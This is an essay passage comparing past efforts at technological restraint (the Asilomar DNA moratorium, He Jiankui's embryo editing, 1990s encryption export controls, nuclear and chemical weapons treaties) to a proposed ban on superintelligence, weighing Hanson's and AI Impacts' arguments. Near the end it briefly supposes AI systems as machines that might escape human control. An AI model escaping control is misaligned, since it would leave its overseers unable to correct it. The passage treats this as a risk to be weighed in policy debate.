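Biologists learned to combine DNA from different species in the early 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, although no law required them to.

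The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous ones. The US government issued guidelines the next year and later relaxed them as experience showed that most of the work was safer than people had feared. By 1982 American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

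Asilomar is a good example of a pause that ended when it should have, but the pause was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, nobody was yet making money from them, and the scientists who had to stop had proposed the pause themselves. It also did not restrain the Soviet weapons programme, which was then starting to use the same techniques.

Voluntary restraint worked less well for editing human embryos. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists had broadly agreed that it was too soon to try this. The GW Regulatory Studies Center treats the episode as proof that ethical consensus means little without enforcement.

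A third child was born the following year. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Most other scientists kept to the norm, and no wave of similar births followed in the next few years, even though many laboratories had the tools. That outcome is tolerable for embryo editing because one scientist can harm only a few children before anybody notices. With superintelligence, a single breach might be enough to cause the disaster, so a law that mainly punished people afterwards would be of little use.

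### Encryption software

For most of the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a kind of weapon. Companies could easily get permission to export a product only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a group of ordinary computers to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 128-bit key, the length Americans could use within the US, would take 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as long.

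In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. US export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild it legally.

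Meanwhile, the permitted keys were getting easier to break. In 1995 a researcher in France took eight days to crack a message protected by a 40-bit key, and by early 1997 a graduate student in California needed three and a half hours. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, which American firms could not export. In January 2000 the government gave up most of the controls.

US export controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products abroad for several years, which presumably helped American spies. But they did not stop anyone who was determined to get it. They also left a security flaw that researchers found in 2015. Many websites still accepted the weak keys once required for export, so an attacker could trick a modern browser into using them.

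Encryption is the best historical support for the barn argument. The mathematics was public, and the software could be copied for free and run on any home computer. The government was also trying to restrict encryption after it had already been developed, and had no scarce material to control instead.

### Where AI fits

Four features explain much of the difference between these cases: how cheaply people can copy the technology, whether outsiders can see them making it, how many can make it, and what they lose by going without it. The last two rows of the table assess AI on the same features.

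| Technology | Cost of another copy | Can outsiders see it being made? | Who can make it | Loss from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Usually | A few dozen countries | Large, unless an ally offers protection |
| Biological weapons | Low once someone has a suitable strain | Rarely | Many countries | Small for a nuclear power |
| CFCs | Moderate | Yes, even from the air | A few dozen companies | Small once substitutes exist |
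| Gene-edited children | Moderate | Rarely | Many skilled laboratories | Small for most parents |
| Encryption software | Almost nothing | No | Any good programmer | Large |
| Finished AI models with open weights | Almost nothing | No | Anyone can copy them | Large |
| New frontier AI models | Very high | Usually, though not what the chips are doing | A handful of companies | Possibly enormous |

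Finished open-weight models are most like encryption software. Running them requires chips, which gives governments slightly more leverage, but the 1990s export controls on encryption are still a fair guide to what would happen if a government tried to recall such models.

Training a new frontier model is much more like making a nuclear weapon. In both cases the knowledge is widespread, and the hard part is getting scarce equipment and running a large, conspicuous facility. This suggests that restraint could keep most countries and companies from training such models, but that the few most powerful would be hard to stop.

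The resemblance is also likely to fade. Uranium enrichment became easier to hide when countries switched from enormous, energy-intensive plants to centrifuges, which helped Pakistan and others build bombs. That change took decades, but the computation needed for a given AI ability falls several-fold every year, so training could move from the nuclear end of the table towards the encryption end while a single treaty is still in force.

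The losses from abstaining are harder to judge. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a pause in AI to a pause in electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies too. This is a strong objection to stopping all AI but a weaker one to banning only superintelligence, since other AI could still be developed, much as refrigerators were still made after CFCs were phased out. Aguirre's Tool AI is meant to be a substitute of this kind. It could provide many of the medical and commercial benefits of superintelligence, but it would not give a government the same military advantage.

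The nuclear case suggests a partial remedy. Countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty could expect help with civilian nuclear power, and some also had an ally's promise of protection. The United States and China could similarly offer other countries cheap access to AI in return for not building their own. But they could hardly persuade each other that way, since neither would trust its main rival to supply its defence.

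### Do such lists pick the successes?

Supporters of restraint cite precedents. Aguirre mentions space weapons, eugenics, the bioengineering of humans and nuclear technology. Hunt (2026), in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, cites a nuclear treaty from the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, concedes that these agreements are imperfect. The nuclear treaty was presumably the one that eliminated American and Soviet medium-range missiles, and it collapsed in 2019. Countries have destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention.

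The largest effort to collect examples comes from AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded. Grace had argued that people who fear a dangerous machine should at least consider not building it, an option that Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, called basic and obvious. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists cases in which people had a strong incentive to use a technology and did not, because of ethical concerns or risks to others. The group has investigated three of them:

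| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate | Large countries and global organisations | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic |

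These examples disprove the idea that people always take whatever a technology offers them. But they don't show how often restraint succeeds, because the list deliberately leaves out failures, such as the attempts to restrict encryption and the Soviet biological weapons programme.

A fairer test would be to choose the technologies before looking at what happened to them. For example, one could list every weapon that a major power's generals considered decisive and count how many the major powers gave up. The number would probably be small. No leading nuclear power has given up its nuclear weapons, and the United States renounced biological weapons when it had other means of deterrence. The closest thing to an exception is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against ballistic missiles. Neither country knew how to build a defence that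 worked well, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

This fits the claim by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize that prevention fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, as long as the claim is limited to the strongest countries. Sweden and South Africa are evidence against applying it more broadly. But the history of decisive weapons is a reliable guide to superintelligence only if leaders think they could control it.

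Bias also runs the other way, because weapons that were never built rarely get into history books. People who judge by the technologies around them will therefore underestimate how often somebody decided not to proceed. Few people know, for example, that Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, wanted to design a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built it. Such cases are hard to interpret, though. Teller's bomb may have frightened officials, or they may have seen no use for it, and only the first would count as restraint.

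### Hanson's argument from past fears

In *This time is always different*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the past suggests restraint is usually a mistake, even when it is possible. He observes that the last few centuries brought many huge changes, nearly all of them unprecedented in some respect. People who feared a change often managed to block it in some region for a while, and on average this went badly for the region. Hanson grants that each change probably did carry a risk of huge losses, but he wants concrete reasons to think AI is worse than the others before trying to stop it.

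AI Impacts' own figures partly support Hanson. If the figures are roughly right, caution about nuclear power and vaccine trials has led to a great many deaths. Nuclear power also came up in the discussion of Hanson's essay as the classic example of a blocked technology. The United States still has 94 reactors and France 57, so "blocked" is too strong, but many countries could have built far more.

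This record can make fears about new technologies look less justified than they were, because it leaves out the disasters that restraint prevented. Suppose people feared 100 new technologies, 10 of which would have been disastrous, and blocked 8 of the dangerous ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Of the 82 that went ahead, only 2 would have turned out badly. Someone who looked only at those 82 would conclude that such fears are right about 2% of the time, when the true figure was 10%. The record also couldn't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

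The problem remains even if we look only at blocked changes, as Hanson does. Showing that a region suffered by refusing a technology requires comparing it with a region that adopted it. When a technology is so plainly dangerous that every country gives it up, no such comparison is possible. The regional record therefore leaves out many of the cases in which blocking was wise. CFCs are an exception, because scientists can calculate that, without the treaty, the ozone layer would have been severely damaged by the middle of this century.

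Even if all this is true, Hanson may still be right that most fears are exaggerated, as 90 of the 100 were in the invented example. But a one-in-ten chance of human extinction is very high, so the fact that most past fears were wrong is not enough to dismiss this one. Much depends on the concrete reasons Hanson asks for, and on how one sees AI. Hanson regards AIs as humanity's descendants, who will inherit much of its culture and should be free to differ from their ancestors and to win conflicts with them. Someone who sees them as machines that might escape control will find the same risk much less acceptable.

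Hanson also warns that no committee with the power to block a big change has ever held it back until it looked safe and then let it through. Such committees have typically kept blocking. Asilomar is a partial counterexample, because scientists stopped, met and started again within a year. But they had no legal power to stop anyone, and they wanted to get back to work. Officials in charge of a pause in AI would have that power and little reason to end the pause, so they might well behave as Hanson expects. In the letter that asked for the moratorium, Berg and his colleagues dealt with the risk of an endless pause by also calling for a meeting early the next year to decide what should follow.
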